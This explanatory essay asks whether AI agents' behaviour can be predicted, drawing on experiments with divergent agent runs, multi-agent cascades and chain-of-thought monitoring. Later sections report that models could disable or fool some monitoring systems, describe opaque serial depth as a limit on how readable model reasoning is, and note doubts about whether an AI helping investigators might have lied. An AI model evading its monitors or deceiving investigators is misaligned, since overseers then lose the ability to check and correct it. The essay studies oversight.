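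An inherently serial problem can still have a large shortcut. If a method could predict n steps of a process in √n steps, so that predicting a million steps took only 1,000, the process would be reducible. The problem could still count as inherently serial, because √n grows much faster than any power of log n.

### From one pass to many

The evidence about simplicity bias, pruning and distillation mostly concerns the function a network computes in one pass. Applying a simple function repeatedly can produce behavior that isn't simple, as with the three-neuron network that computes one row of Rule 30 per pass.

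Small differences also compound over many steps. If a compressed model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing a different token from the original at each step, the chance that it writes the same 1,000 tokens is about 37%. Tool calls and replies from people then add information that is in neither model's weights.

Most long runs may still be reducible. A model that can carry out any polynomial-time computation may spend most of its tokens on polite emails, whose endings readers can often guess. But an agent can also run a program and act on the result. If it will sell shares when the millionth cell of Rule 30's centre column is black and buy them when the cell is white, predicting whether it will buy or sell is exactly as hard as predicting the cell.

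### Four causes of surprise

An agent can surprise its developers without doing anything irreducible.

| Cause | What happens | What would prevent the surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | The model draws each token at random from its list of probabilities | Fixing the random draws |
| Sensitivity | A tiny difference grows with each step | Matching the starting state and every later input exactly |
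| Missing information | The outcome depends on a fact the forecaster lacks, such as a customer's reply | Finding out the fact |
| Irreducibility | The forecaster knows everything relevant, but no method is much cheaper than running the process | Only running it |

Only irreducibility supports Wolfram's worry. A process can be very sensitive to small errors and still have an excellent shortcut, although sensitivity is easily mistaken for irreducibility. For example, one process doubles a number between 0 and 1, drops the whole-number part, and repeats. An error of one billionth in the starting number grows to about the size of the whole range in 30 steps. But if the starting number is exactly 1/7, the values cycle through 2/7, 4/7, and 1/7. The value after 1,000 steps is therefore 2/7, because 1,000 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3.

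The usual measure of sensitivity is the Lyapunov exponent, λ, which *Chaos in reason* (2026) applies to models' written reasoning. Over t steps, the distance between two nearby starting points grows by a factor of roughly e^(λt). For the doubling process, λ is about 0.69. A positive λ is a standard sign of chaos but not of irreducibility.

### How far repeated runs diverge

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports the largest of these measurements, from 60,000 runs of programming agents on 500 real software faults. The agents were built on three open models, and each set-up ran ten times on each task. Two runs of the same task typically differed within the first 1% of their tokens. For DeepSWE-preview, one of the models, the median first difference came at the fifth token.

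Setting the temperature to 0, so that a model always chooses its most likely token, delayed the first difference to a median of token 56 but did not prevent it. The remaining variation comes largely from rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. A server may add numbers in a different order depending on how it groups requests, and when two tokens are nearly tied, that can change which one the model chooses.

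In one example at temperature 0, two runs were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run searched only one file and put its fix in the wrong place. The second searched a whole directory and corrected the fault.

Such splits often decide whether the model solves a task. In one set-up, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks on average. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that in five attempts it would solve 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time, so success depended on the run for about 37% of the tasks. For Devstral-2, a stronger model in a different set-up, this share was about 27%. Better models may be more consistent, though two cases can't establish a trend. Setting the temperature to 0 to remove the randomness can lower performance. In another set-up, it reduced DeepSWE-preview's average from 31.4% to 20.4%.

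These experiments mix the effects of random sampling, rounding and sensitivity to small changes. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) separate them in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*. They had committees of five models discuss policy questions for 20 rounds, on a system so tightly controlled that exact reruns were identical. When they changed a question's wording or layout but kept its meaning, the discussions drifted apart, and the committee often recommended a different policy. The recommendation usually changed less often when the models judged independently, so the discussion amplified differences that were already there.

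The growth was fairly slow. In commercial systems, where even identical prompts gave different discussions, Shimao and colleagues report exponents between 0.022 and 0.095 per round for one scenario. At those rates, a difference grows by a factor of 1.5 to 5 between round 3 and round 20. They don't claim to have proved chaos. They also found that the growth slowed when the models could see fewer of the earlier arguments. These results are good evidence of sensitivity that a designer can partly control, but not of irreducibility, because nobody tested whether a method that needs less computation could have predicted the committee's decision.

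### Groups of models

A group of models can be easier to predict than one of its members. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) simulated 1,000 agents on several social networks. Each agent received a political post and the number of its contacts that had shared it, then decided whether to share it.

Baumann and Starnini first measured how a single agent responds, asking it 200 times for each combination of contacts and sharers. An agent almost never shared a post when 2 of its 10 contacts had, but it shared between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. A prediction based only on the fraction of contacts who had shared therefore failed. Adding the number of contacts let a standard calculation using averages correctly predict how far each post spread, including the point at which a small start became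 a large cascade.

This is a real shortcut, but it takes a lot of preparation. Measuring every combination takes over two million queries per post, while simulating one cascade probably takes a few thousand. The method starts to save queries after hundreds of cascades, and can then be used on other networks with almost no extra computation. It works partly because these agents, which run on one small model, have no memory and respond only to the numbers they are shown.

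Memory makes some groups much less predictable. *Indirect tipping* (2026) describes populations in which the agents' memories are so correlated that chance events can redirect the whole group, even though averages generally predict large populations well. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) repeats the same choices in parallel "worlds" to test whether early decisions change where a group ends up. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) reports a more regular pattern, in which large groups whose members copied whoever was doing best tended towards poor results for everyone.

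Groups outside the laboratory can be far less tidy. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines a group at OpenAI. According to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*, the group's roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

### Running a copy first

A developer can copy software, unlike weather or people. Even if an agent's computation has no shortcut, the developer can run a copy in advance and see what the copy does. This takes as much work as the real run, so it doesn't make the process reducible, but the forecast is still useful if it arrives in time.

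Running a copy of the model works well for a closed task, such as proving a theorem, provided the developer fixes the random draws and the order of arithmetic, as Shimao and colleagues did. Once somebody has checked the copy's output, it can serve as the answer.

A developer can copy an agent that negotiates with a supplier, but not the supplier. To forecast the negotiation by running the copy, somebody has to invent the supplier's replies, and the forecast holds only while the real replies match. The experiments on rewording suggest that even replies with the same meaning can change the course of the negotiation. *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026) similarly points out that exact replay shows whether the same start leads to the same transcript, but not what happens from slightly different starts. The paper also cautions that a different course does not always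 lead to a different final decision.

A developer can run many copies of an agent with varied replies and count the results. This estimates how often the agent does various things instead of predicting what it will do, and rare behaviour takes many runs to find. If an agent does something harmful once in 10,000 runs, the developer needs about 30,000 test runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

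### Reading the reasoning

If a single pass can't do long calculations, a model has to do them by writing down intermediate steps, which people can read. A model's opaque serial depth is the longest sequence of steps it can do without producing something readable. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) gives a method for calculating an upper limit on this depth.

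*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, finds that a version of this measure mostly follows the number of layers in open models and has grown slowly in recent years. It describes written reasoning as currently valuable for overseeing models. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the most advanced models relied on reasoning in ordinary language for hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning was likely to work. Existing monitoring systems caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied and models could disable or fool some of them.

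New designs could make the written record much less useful. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses models that feed their internal values back through the same layers, which adds sequential steps without adding text. DiffusionGemma, an experimental relative of Google's Gemma models, revises a whole stretch of text over several rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that the upper limit on the model's opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of the comparable Gemma model if people can't interpret the intermediate rounds, but only 1.1 times if they can.

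The theory implies that information must pass through the written tokens, but not that the tokens mean what they appear to mean. In the proof by Li and colleagues, the tokens are the outputs of logic gates, so a page of them would be an accurate record of the computation but almost unreadable.

The amount of text is a more immediate problem. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators of the OpenAI group considered manual analysis "completely infeasible" in the time they had. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, and weren't confident they would have noticed if it had lied.

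As of late 2026, reading a model's reasoning is useful but not reliable enough to be a guarantee. It also offers a different kind of protection than a forecast does, because a monitor that reads a plan at step 500 may stop the action at step 501 even if no one could have predicted that plan at the start.

### Stable averages, uncertain outcomes

Averages over many runs are much steadier than single runs. In the experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, an agent's score over all 500 tasks had a standard deviation of about one or two percentage points, even though many individual results changed. This steadiness isn't evidence of a simple mechanism, because the average would have a standard deviation of only 2.2 points even if every task were an independent coin toss.

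A stable average is more useful to someone exposed to many runs than to someone exposed to one. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's records in one of every 10,000 runs, and customers run it a million times a month. An insurer can expect about 100 claims a month, give or take 10 or so, and set a price. A hospital about to run the agent once on its only copy of its patient records knows that the risk is small, but can't tell from the average whether that run will delete them.

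The insurer's calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. Copies of one model share the same weights, so a single misleading web page may affect thousands of them in the same way. If the copies also read each other's messages, one early mistake can spread through the group. A month with a million runs may then be as hard to forecast as a single run.
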